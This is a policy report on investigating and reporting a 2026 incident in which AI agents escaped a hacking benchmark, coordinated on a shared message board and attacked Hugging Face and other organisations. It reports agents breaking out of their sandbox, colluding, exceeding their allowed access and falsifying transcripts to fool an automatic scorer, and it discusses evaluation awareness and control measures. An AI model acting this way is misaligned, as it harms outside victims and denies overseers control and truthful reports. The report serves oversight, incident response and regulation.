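|---|---|---|
| Written answers | Which models took part, whether they still exist, and what the developer has tested | The victim has to trust the developer, whose staff may be wrong |
| Tests the developer runs on request | Whether the model misbehaves in a situation the victim describes | The developer can pick favourable settings or report only some runs |
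| Supervised queries | How the model responds to tasks the examiner chooses | Short sessions miss rare or slow behaviour |
| Free queries with the original harness | How often the behaviour occurs, what triggers it, and whether a fix holds | The model may get out again, or somebody may steal it |
| Search of training data | Whether similar behaviour occurred in training, and whether the developer's system rewarded it | It exposes trade secrets and private data, and shows a link without proving a cause |
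| Retraining experiments | Whether one part of the training caused the behaviour | They are expensive and produce new models that may be dangerous |

Written answers are more useful if the developer formally attests to them. METR had only one transcript from before 6 July, so it relied on OpenAI's attestation that METR was missing no critical steps from the previous ten days. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a rule that OpenAI has since agreed on with Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so. A victim could ask for the same arrangement.

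If the developer runs the tests, both sides should agree on the number of runs beforehand, and the victim should get every transcript. Hugging Face could build a decoy of its dataset service and ask OpenAI to run agents against it. The decoy would have to leave out details of Hugging Face's current defences, or it would reveal them to OpenAI's staff and possibly to a future model.

Supervised queries have a precedent in the independent tests of early model checkpoints that OpenAI has supported since GPT-4. But a session of an hour or two would have been too short to show the July behaviour, because the agent that founded the main message board posted its first message there about seven hours after discovering that it could create folders on the package server.

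The original harness matters because a model's performance also depends on the task environment and the setup around it, as OpenAI points out in its advice on outside evaluations. In July the environment included a package server that many other agents were using at the same time. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on the board. An investigator who ran one agent alone would not have seen these interactions.

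A useful experiment would therefore run many agents at once, split into four groups by whether their tasks are solvable and whether they share a server. If only the agents with impossible tasks and a shared server attacked the decoy, the test setup would be most of the problem. If all four groups attacked it, Hugging Face would have much more reason to worry about the model and related models.

Such an experiment needs a network with no route to the internet. The UK AI Security Institute lost control of other companies' models in July while testing them, so an outside examiner can cause a second incident while studying the first. The model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) should also stay on the developer's premises, because a thief who copies them has the whole model. A good result would still leave some doubt, because an agent that recognises a decoy may leave it alone.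 Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) refers to earlier joint work with OpenAI, which found that models' awareness of being evaluated affects their behaviour.

An investigator can search the training data without running the model, by having another AI read training transcripts and count how often agents got around broken tasks and how often they earned a reward for it. Only retraining tests the cause directly. The developer removes the suspect part of the data, trains the model again and checks whether the behaviour goes away. It could do this with a smaller model to save money, but the result might not hold for the larger one.

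### The terms of the METR and Redwood investigation

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research first worked at OpenAI's offices from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July, the only visit OpenAI had originally planned. OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 6 August, after they asked how it had put the data together, and again on 15 and 16 August, to fill gaps they had noted in their second draft.

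During these six days they spoke in some depth with nine researchers. They could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They took no payment apart from the free model time. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report. METR also made corrections and edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. METR did not see OpenAI's own report before publication and had no mandate to check it.

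OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July. It chose 26 June because a model first gained administrator access to the package server that day, and 13 July because the final meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened then. These limits are sensible for a study of one attack, but they excluded the training incidents in May and the break-in at OpenAI on 19 July, so METR couldn't compare the three.

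Six of the seven agreed questions resembled ones that METR had proposed for such investigations. They covered the models, their instructions, the order of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment and collaboration. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the benchmark had contributed to the misbehaviour, and METR's answer was essentially yes. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30–40% of the benchmark's target programs cannot be exploited through the intended flaw, and an agent with an impossible task tends to look widely for ways to cheat.

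That was a fair question, but it was the one most likely to shift some of the blame away from OpenAI's training. The terms left out three other questions on METR's list: whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, how it arose in training, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They also didn't cover OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage, or the quality of the company's investigation and planned fixes.

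Answering the question about worse behaviour properly required running the internal research model, which drove about 95% of the agents in the attack. Even OpenAI's researchers could not use it, because the company had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access" after the incident.

Locking the model away was a reasonable way to contain it, but it also ruled out every level of access that involves running the model, including tests by OpenAI on a victim's behalf. The encryption suggests that OpenAI still has a copy, which it could restore in a sealed environment for an examiner. A harmed party should therefore ask the developer in the first few days to keep the model's weights as well as its logs. A search of the training data could go ahead while the model stays locked.

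### Criticism and METR's reply

The harshest published criticism was of OpenAI's control over the investigation. In *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) credit OpenAI for inviting outsiders and call the three investigators some of the most respected people in their field. But they object that OpenAI chose the investigators and decided what they saw, despite having a great deal at stake. They also think three people and six days were far too few for so much material.

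The investigators agree with much of this. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI to read the data, and wrote that the team's understanding of the attack had changed greatly on the last visit. Cotra wrote that the world shouldn't have to rely on companies to bring in investigators voluntarily. In *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, Perrigo (2026) reports that the researchers warned their dependence on OpenAI's models could weaken the findings.

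Some readers went further and argued that the investigation should not be called independent, since OpenAI could redact the report, supplied the computing power and could choose not to invite METR next time. METR replies to some of this in two footnotes. In one, it says its standard policy is to accept free credits but no payment. In the other, it admits that fear of deterring developers affected its drafting and adds that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies.

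METR has the stronger case that its findings are honest. It contradicted OpenAI on why the agents attacked and revealed that agents had falsified parts of their transcripts. An investigator protecting OpenAI would probably have left both out.

The critics' objection to the scope is stronger. An honest investigator can still answer only the questions it has agreed to, and the excluded questions were the ones whose answers would show Hugging Face whether to expect another attack. METR also knows that a developer who dislikes a report can refuse the next request, which puts pressure on even an honest investigator.

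### What METR proposed

METR published its own plan for such investigations on 28 July, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the plan, under which developers would systematically log incidents where agents act against their users' or developers' intentions and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them closely. METR had already documented 44 such incidents at four companies in its report on the first months of 2026, so developers would need a way to choose which ones to investigate in depth.

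Investigators would first establish what happened, including which models and safeguards were involved, whether the agents deceived people or colluded, and how their reasoning developed. They would then look for the root cause by trying to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and find out whether it had emerged suddenly. They would also judge whether the developer's planned fixes would address that cause. The table compares the access METR wanted with what it had in August.

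| METR's proposal | The August investigation |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | No access to the main model |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments in which the agents worked | About 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from the week of the attack |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| Search the training data for similar incidents | Not included |
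| Retraining experiments, for the most thorough investigations | Not included |
| Weeks or months of work | Six days |

METR accepts that a quick, narrow investigation can be useful because it gives the public and other parties the basic facts sooner. The August work fits that description fairly well. It would be a good first stage if a second investigation of the July attack followed, but OpenAI has not announced one.

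### Evaluators inside the companies

Developers have since given evaluators much deeper access, though for general assessments, not to investigate past attacks. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that Anthropic opened its internal systems to METR in October. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, and Anthropic kept the right to require redactions.

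OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access too. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, the research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. Researchers quickly complained that the programme fell far short of the promise, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz agrees, but he is glad that OpenAI chose credible partners when nobody had forced it to.

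METR's part of the programme is close to what it asked for in July. It will study OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can sample checkpoints from the run, read its transcripts and monitoring records, choose its own priorities, and do experiments to draw out misbehaviour. If METR finds agents helping each other cheat during that training and can publish the finding, Hugging Face would learn something about the risk from OpenAI's later models.

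That condition is a serious problem in Transluce's agreement. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access, starting in early December, to a handful of models and their raw chains of thought. At least one of the models is internal-only. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access, though Transluce will report what it asked for and whether OpenAI agreed. But Transluce may not publish any results about internal-only models. The unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If Transluce found that an internal model tended to attack other companies, the companies that the model had already attacked might not find out, even though the committee would know.

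Deep access can also produce a report that outsiders can't check. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was still able to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it.

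Victims and evaluators may also differ on timing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants assessors to give it time to fix what they find before they publish. Delaying disclosure to the public makes sense for the same reasons as an embargo on a software flaw. But a company that the model has already attacked needs the findings immediately, in confidence.

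### How aviation does it

According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), if OpenAI or Anthropic had kept quiet about their July incidents, no independent institution would have discovered them, confirmed what happened or required the companies to disclose them. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams compare the situation with plane crashes and write that no US agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's conduct. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony, examine the systems involved and work with groups such as METR.

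International rules normally put the country where an aircraft crashed in charge of the investigation. The countries of the airline and the manufacturer may each send a representative, with advisers from the companies. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board can make a company a formal party if it was involved in the accident and can supply technical staff. The board does not accept lawyers, insurers or people representing claimants as a party. The manufacturer takes part, often because few others understand the aircraft well enough, but it doesn't run the investigation.

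The investigators also control the evidence. They take charge of the wreckage and the flight recorders, and the manufacturer cannot choose which days of data they see. The countries that took part usually get 60 days to comment on the draft report. The investigating country then publishes the final report, within a year if possible. Some evidence, such as cockpit voice recordings, stays private, but the investigating authority, not the airline, decides what to withhold.

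Under similar rules, an investigator would have taken copies of OpenAI's package server, transcripts and models around 20 July. OpenAI's engineers would have helped to interpret them, and OpenAI could have asked to keep trade secrets out of the report. But it could not have limited the investigator to seven questions or withheld the main model.

This system offers victims limited benefits. A country whose citizens died can send an expert to the site, but that expert has narrower rights than the manufacturer's side, and passengers' families take no part in the analysis. Investigations aim to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame, and US law keeps the board's reports out of lawsuits for damages. Hugging Face might do well under such rules, because part of the incident happened on its own systems and it has staff who could help investigate. The veterinary clinic has no such expertise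 and would have to wait for the report.

AI investigators would also face two problems that air investigators mostly don't. Competitors can learn from a model and its training data how to build the next one, so the investigating body would need very good security. It would also have to work faster. A year-long investigation is tolerable when an aircraft type stays in service for decades, but Jackson and Ford noted in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were about to release new models while the causes of the July attack were still unclear. Reporting in METR's two stages, with basic facts after a few weeks and the root cause later, would help.

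### Who could act for the victim

Hugging Face contributed evidence to OpenAI's investigation, but there is no public sign that the company had any say in it. The two companies compared credentials and hostnames on 20 July and cooperated on forensics afterwards. METR checked one date against Hugging Face's published timeline. No public account describes Hugging Face's staff reading the agents' transcripts, suggesting questions for METR or testing a model. They may have done some of this privately.

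Hugging Face could send someone to examine a model on its behalf. For many victims, the obvious choice is a forensic firm, because it works for the client, is used to keeping secrets and knows how to prepare evidence for a court. But few such firms have much experience testing advanced AI models. The victim should also check who else the firm works for. CrowdStrike, for example, was already working for OpenAI on this incident.

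Non-profit evaluators such as METR have the skills to examine an unreleased model and sometimes work at the developer's offices. But their agreements are with the developer, and they have no duty to tell a victim anything. A three-way agreement could change this. The victim would submit questions, the evaluator would test the model, and the developer would let the evaluator share the answers in confidence with the victim's security staff. The developer could remove trade secrets, but could not withhold an answer about whether the model is likely to attack again. The victim, or a fund to which all developers contribute, should pay for the computing.

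EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. The victim can't repeat the tests itself, so a three-way agreement should let a second evaluator rerun them with the same settings.

A government AI institute could protect secrets better than most other examiners and doesn't depend on a developer for money. It may still need the developer's consent to see an unreleased model. It can also have a conflict of interest. The UK institute's own test agents approached people in July, for example, and it would have a conflict if one of those people asked it for help. In that case, another country's institute or a non-profit should examine the model.

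Hugging Face would probably do best to have its own security team examine the logs and an evaluator examine the model. The clinic has neither the staff nor the money for this, and it doesn't need a model examined to get its database back. Written answers to a few questions would be enough, and a national CERT could ask for them on its behalf.

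## What a national CERT receives and can pass on

A national CERT could put the clinic's questions to the developer. The clinic wants its database back, but the CERT has to think about every other organisation in its country, so it also wants to know whose servers the agent tried before and after the clinic's. Most CERTs can't demand records from a foreign company, so the quality of their warnings depends on what victims, developers and other agencies send them.

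### What a CERT needs that one victim doesn't

When a report comes in, the CERT's staff check that it is real, help the victim contain the damage and work out who else might have the same problem. They then warn those organisations and CERTs in other countries.

A victim can search its logs for an address read out over the phone, but a CERT may have to send that address to several hundred organisations, so it needs indicators of compromise in a machine-readable format that their security software can load. Hugging Face wrote on 16 July that it had extracted indicators from the attack, but its public statement didn't include any. A CERT working only from this statement, as ThaiCERT apparently was for its bulletin of 21 July, had no indicators to pass on.

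The CERT also needs a list of other likely victims. Only the developer can compile most of it, using its record of the agents' outgoing connections. The developer could sort that record by country and send each national CERT its own part. The CERT can often find out who uses the addresses in it.

Finally, the CERT has to judge whether the agent is still running, because that decides whether it phones people tonight or puts a paragraph in next week's bulletin. In July, even an honest answer from OpenAI would have changed several times before the company shut down the last known checkpoint on 29 July. Staff reported on 23 July that the whole model family had been shut down, but OpenAI did not stop all training and use of the internal research model and models derived from it until 25 July. A CERT should therefore ask for a dated answer that explains how the developer checked, and ask again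 a few days later.

### Who has to report, and to whom

Under the main reporting rules in Europe and the United States, the CERT receives only part of this information. The table shows the rules as of early December 2026.

| Rule and status | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Content | Is the victim told? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2, an EU security law (in force through national laws, some of them late) | Mostly medium and large organisations in listed sectors, such as energy, health and cloud services | A significant incident affecting their own services | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a notification, a month more for the final report | National CERT or another authority | Severity, suspected cause, indicators if available | The victim files the report, and sometimes has to tell its customers |
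| Cyber Resilience Act, EU (reporting duties since 11 September 2026) | Makers of software and connected devices | A flaw that attackers are exploiting, or a severe incident affecting the product's security | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a final report | National CERT and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | The product, the flaw and the fix | Affected users, yes |
| GDPR, EU data protection law (in force) | The organisation responsible for the personal data | A breach of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk | 72 hours after learning of it | Data protection authority | Kinds and numbers of people and records, likely effects, remedies | People at high risk, yes |
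| EU AI Act and Code of Practice (duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026) | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | A serious incident | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on severity | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Timeline, harm, affected parties, the model's role, root cause | No duty |
| SB 53, California (in force since January 2026) | Frontier developers | A critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | State Office of Emergency Services, or for the 24-hour report an authority such as the police | Date, reason for reporting, short description | No duty |
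| RAISE Act, New York (due to start in January 2027) | Frontier developers | Same definition as California's | 72 hours | New York State | Much the same as California's | No duty |
| US critical-infrastructure rule (not in force) | Covered infrastructure organisations | A substantial cyber incident, or a ransom payment | 72 hours after reasonably believing an incident occurred, 24 hours after paying | CISA | The attack, the flaws and the methods used | The victim files the report |

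According to Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, CISA proposed the US incident reporting rule in April 2024 and missed an October 2025 legal deadline to finish it. The final version went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still pending on 10 November. Until it takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA, and reporting is voluntary for everyone else.

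In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the GDPR deadline for reporting breaches to 96 hours, limiting the requirement to high-risk breaches, and creating a single entry point for reports under several laws. Anyone about to file should check whether the proposal has become law.

NIS2, the GDPR and the US rule require the attacked organisation to report, and it can report only what it saw. The AI laws require the developer, who has the transcripts, to report, but to the AI Office or a state emergency office, neither of which is a CERT. The two reports can therefore end up with different agencies that may never compare them, and the CERT usually gets only the attacked organisation's report, which doesn't explain the attack.

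The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to what a CERT needs. A report under the Code includes the affected parties, the chain of events and the corrective measures, according to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Developers must send updates every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. A CERT would use the list of affected parties to warn people, but the Code does not require the AI Office to pass the list on.

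A harmed party can report an incident without waiting for the developer to do so. Companies that signed the Code must give third parties a clear way to report incidents to them, and OpenAI signed all of it. SB 53 also requires California to accept reports from members of the public. The clinic could report either way once it suspected an AI agent was involved, and its national CERT could help it write the report.

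The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties began two months after the July attack, so they did not apply to it. If a similar attack happened now, JFrog might have to warn a CERT about the flaws in Artifactory within 24 hours of learning that somebody was exploiting them. But the Act defines an actively exploited flaw as one that a "malicious actor" has exploited without the system owner's permission. OpenAI owned the server, its own agents attacked it, and nobody meant any harm. A lawyer could argue for or against a duty to report in such a case, and JFrog would be wise to report anyway.

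### The July dates under three rules

If NIS2, the Code of Practice and SB 53 had all applied to the Hugging Face attack, each deadline would have depended on whether it was counted from when the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems (11 July) or from when OpenAI realised that its agents were probably responsible (20 July). NIS2 might actually have applied to Hugging Face, which hosts other people's software and has customers in Europe.

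| Rule | Counting from the harm, 11 July | Counting from OpenAI's awareness, 20 July | Under the rule's own wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2, 72-hour notification | 14 July | 23 July | 16 July, because Hugging Face files and cut off the intruder on 13 July |
| Code of Practice, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach | 16 July | 25 July | 25 July |
| SB 53, 15 days | 26 July | 4 August | 4 August |

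OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July, well before both developer deadlines if they are counted from when it learned of the incident. The five-day deadline would have expired four days before OpenAI knew of the incident if it were counted from when the harm occurred.

If the five-day reporting deadline ran from the start of the harm, developers would have a strong reason to monitor their agents, because a company that didn't notice an attack within five days would already have broken the rule. But this would penalise a careful company for an attack that was very hard to detect, and it might make a company that finds an old incident less willing to admit it. The deadline could instead run from when the developer learns of the attack, with the report still required to state when the harm began and when the first warning came. The regulator could then see how long the developer took to notice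 the attack and ask it to explain any delay.

A reporting deadline that starts when a developer learns of an incident works better when the developer knows about the incident but is slow to report it. In the Medicare case, a 15-day deadline counted from OpenAI's own record of the break-in would have ended on 27 August, two weeks before the company emailed Services Australia. Under a law like California's, however, the report would have gone to a government office, which would still have had to pass it on. The same deadline would not have helped Hugging Face, because almost all of the delay in that case came before OpenAI knew.

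The result also depends on what the developer must be aware of before the deadline starts to run. On 5 July, OpenAI's responders learned that agents had taken administrator control of a server. If that had counted as a reportable incident, a five-day deadline would have fallen on 10 July, the day before agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. A 15-day deadline running from the monitoring alert of 27 June would have fallen on 12 July, the day after they entered. Nobody could have named Hugging Face as the next victim in either report, but writing one would have made somebody senior look at what the agents were doing.

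The US rule's wording is a good compromise. Its reporting clock would start when an organisation reasonably believes that an incident has occurred, which is after the first odd alert but before the organisation is certain.

### Whether the law covers an unreleased model

Neither the EU's rules nor California's clearly cover the July attack. The EU Code's term "serious cybersecurity breach" describes the attack well, but the AI Act may not apply to the model that did most of the damage. California's SB 53 does cover models that only the developer's staff use, but the attack hardly fits its definition of an incident.

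In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act creates the duty to report serious incidents. As The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out, that duty begins when a developer places a model on the market, and OpenAI never released the internal research model. The Act also excludes research, testing and development before that point.

The European Commission is testing how far this exemption goes. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the AI Office had sent formal requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews story, adds that the office had found the companies' voluntary documents insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, did not name the companies but said that the requests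 had gone to the developers of the most advanced models and covered three topics, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, *'AI must remain under human direction'*, 2026).

Barry Scannell, a lawyer at the firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act clearly doesn't apply to development and testing. He called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent that escapes from a test as one its developer has put into service. An anonymous Commission official agreed that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but argued that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in Hugging Face's case. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

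Scannell has the better reading of the text, at least for the internal research model. The exclusion depends on whether the developer has released the model, not on whether the model has stayed contained. The exclusion doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", but this gives the Commission little support, because the Act defines that as testing that a company carries out outside the laboratory to gather data, which hardly describes an escape.

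The Commission has a stronger case with GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sold to the public and which powered about 5% of the agents. OpenAI could respond that the test version ran without the product's safeguards. For Anthropic, the strength of the case depends largely on whether each model was on the market on the day of its incident.

Commission officials could also treat the escapes as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg. Stanciuc (2026) summarises Bloomberg's report in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Formal investigations could open in December 2026 or slip to January. The Commission has publicly confirmed only that it sent requests and is assessing the replies.

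In October, about three months after the Hugging Face attack, the Commission asked the companies, among other things, whether the breaches had affected any organisations based in the EU. Even the regulator with the strongest powers over these companies apparently still didn't have a list of European victims, so a CERT in Germany or France could hardly have got one from the Commission. But the Commission can fine a developer for supplying incomplete information, so developers have more reason to answer its questions fully than a CERT's.

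Nobody has explained under which obligation OpenAI filed its incident report on the German wiki. The agents stole nothing, and The Next Web notes that an incident without measurable harm has no obvious reporting deadline.

California's law leaves a different gap. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, go through the four kinds of critical safety incident in SB 53. Three require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over a billion dollars in damage. The fourth requires no injury, but several things must be true together:

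- a frontier model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring;
- it did so outside an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour;
- the way it did so showed materially increased catastrophic risk.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly because ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking skill rather than to bring out deception. Their reading seems closer to the law's wording.

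They were writing in July, when nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide anything. METR's later finding that agents had falsified parts of their transcripts to fool an automatic scorer considerably strengthens the case for deception. The requirement of increased catastrophic risk is still the hardest to meet, and the developer is the first to judge whether its own incident meets it. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 use the same definition, so they have the same gap. None of the escapes at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta triggered California's law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, which cites Politico.

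KQED reports that OpenAI told Bloomberg it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities about the attack, but OpenAI doesn't seem to have said which ones or when. Police forces and CERTs don't always share such reports, so a victim that goes to the police, as Hugging Face did, should also send its report to the CERT.

Arnold and Llerena want the duty to report to depend on how much an incident would change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. That would suit a regulator, but a CERT would do better with a plainer trigger, such as an unauthorized login, because even a tired engineer can apply it. They also suggest that incidents like the Hugging Face attack could have relaxed deadlines, with a simple notice first where reporting quickly would interfere with repairs. The full explanation can wait, but other victims need the notice immediately.

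### How incident sharing works

A CERT has to know how widely it may share the information it receives. Security teams use labels from the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) for this, which FIRST maintains. The sender chooses the label.

| Label | Who may see the information | Example from an agent's attack |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the named recipients | A stolen credential that still works |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | The recipient's organisation, as needed | Extracts from transcripts about that organisation |
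| TLP:AMBER | The organisation and its clients, as needed | Which customers' keys the agent read |
| TLP:GREEN | The wider security community, but not the public | Addresses and file hashes |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | A public warning |

Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) labels are a convention and have no legal force by themselves. They work because a team that ignores them soon stops receiving reports. But if a developer labels its whole report TLP:RED, the CERT that receives it can't warn anybody. The developer should split the report in two, with the indicators in one part under TLP:GREEN and everything sensitive in the other.

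STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression) is a standard file format for threat information. It breaks an incident down into objects, such as indicators, flaws, malware and attackers, and records how they are related. For the clinic's incident, the CERT would create an indicator for the address 203.0.113.24, valid from 14:02 UTC, and link it to an object describing the use of a leaked password. A companion protocol, TAXII, lets subscribers' computers collect new objects automatically, so another clinic could start searching for the address within minutes.

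The indicator should also have an end time, which STIX allows, because the address belongs to a cloud provider that may assign it to an innocent customer the next day. Anyone who blocked Modal's addresses for months after the July attack might have locked out many legitimate users.

Many industries also have an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), through which members exchange warnings. Banks and hospitals have well-established ones. A bank can report an attack to its ISAC, which removes the bank's name and sends the indicators to the other members. The clinic and the German wiki probably belong to no ISAC and would depend on the CERT. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for an ISAC for AI security, which would be a natural place for developers to send indicators from their own agents.

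Companies share more when the legal risk of sharing is lower. In the United States, they rely on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects them from liability when they share indicators and defensive measures under its rules. JD Supra's *On the Sixth Day of Data* notes that the law doesn't require anyone to report an incident, and that it lapsed on 1 October 2025 before Congress extended it that November. Another stopgap keeps the protections in place until 11 December 2026, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Three dozen business groups are pressing Congress for a ten-year renewal, according to *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* (Geller, 2026).

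Even if Congress renews the law, it may not protect a developer that shares much more than indicators. Addresses, malicious code and attack methods are clearly covered. A transcript also contains the developer's instructions, long stretches of reasoning and perhaps other people's data, much of which isn't needed to describe the attack. A cautious lawyer would let the developer share the indicators but not the transcript. In Europe, under NIS2, notifying an incident does not in itself increase an organisation's liability, but this doesn't necessarily protect everything in the notification.

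CISA has tried to adapt these practices to AI. In January 2025, after two exercises with companies and foreign partners, its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a partnership with industry, published the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*. The playbook explains how to share information about AI incidents voluntarily, provides checklists of what to send, and describes what CISA does with the information. It mainly covers attacks on AI systems, such as stealing a model or corrupting its training data. A developer whose AI agents attack someone else can use the same contacts, but the checklists were not written for that case.

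The large developers can also share information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 the forum announced an agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. One developer could then tell another what it has just seen, and the other could search its logs for the same thing. But Anthropic says it started its review in July because of OpenAI's public announcement, and neither company has mentioned a private warning through the forum. The victims aren't members, so a warning there would reach them only if a developer passed it on.

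### Fields to add for agent incidents

Existing formats describe an agent's attack much as they would a person's. A CERT can record the July addresses, malicious files and flaws in STIX, but the format has no standard object for an AI model. The closest is "tool", which covers ordinary software that attackers misuse. Its suggested types of attacker include criminals, nation states and insiders who cause harm by accident, but none of these describes agents that nobody told to attack.

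CISA's new reporting form, introduced on 9 November 2026, seems to have the same weakness. According to Mascellino, it asks whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider, and describes the activity using MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. The Hugging Face intrusion and an attack by a foreign intelligence service would presumably both be classed as hacking.

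STIX lets users define extensions, so CERTs and developers could agree on extra fields without waiting for a new version of the standard. These would be the most useful:

| Field | Entry for the July attack | What the CERT can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer and operator | OpenAI in both roles | Phone the right company |
| Model and its other names | GPT-5.6 Sol, and the internal research model, also called HPIM and "Internal Model 1" | Match reports that use different names |
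| Release status | One released, one internal | Tell whether people in its country could be running the model |
| Harness and safeguards | A test setup without the product's filters | Judge whether customers' agents might do the same |
| Assigned task | A test of hacking skill | Judge whether to expect extortion or the sale of data |
| Number of agents and how they communicate | About 700, through a shared message board | Warn victims that blocking one agent may not stop the others |
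| Running or stopped | Stopped, with the time, the method of checking and the next check | Decide how urgent the warning is |
| Transcript reference | Run numbers, file hashes, who holds the files and when they will delete them | Ask for the records in time |
| Outside copies | Storage accounts and shortened links | Ask the services to take the data down |

The field for other names would have been useful straight away. KQED repeated a Bloomberg report that three OpenAI models had attacked Hugging Face, but OpenAI's technical report describes two. The day before it announced the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had also disclosed a separate one in which another unreleased model escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub. Someone at a CERT reading these reports in July could easily have mixed up the models or counted one of them twice.

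The transcript field should contain only a reference to the transcripts. Sending whole transcripts to dozens of CERTs would spread credentials and trade secrets, and few CERTs would have time to read that much text. With the run numbers and the deletion date, a CERT can ask the developer to preserve the right files and then request a few passages.

Each entry also needs a source and a date, so that a reader can tell a developer's statement from a victim's guess. On 16 July, Hugging Face would have had to write "unknown" for the developer and the model. The report would still have been worth sending, because if another company had reported an unknown agent with the same message format that week, a CERT could have connected the two attacks before anyone knew whose agents they were. The CERT could then have asked every large developer, in confidence, whether it recognised the format.

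### Confidential reports and uninformed victims

Developers have good arguments for reporting to governments in confidence. A company that expects its report to appear in the press will have its lawyers shorten it. Arnold and Llerena point out that companies that report voluntarily attract more scrutiny than those that say nothing. They would let companies anonymise and combine some reports, so that no company suffers for finding a problem, and they want clear rules to protect trade secrets. The US government already offers victims similar confidentiality, since CISA can protect voluntarily submitted information from public disclosure.

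Experts who advise the Commission say many incidents may go unreported, according to Euronews. A promise of confidentiality might get some of them reported.

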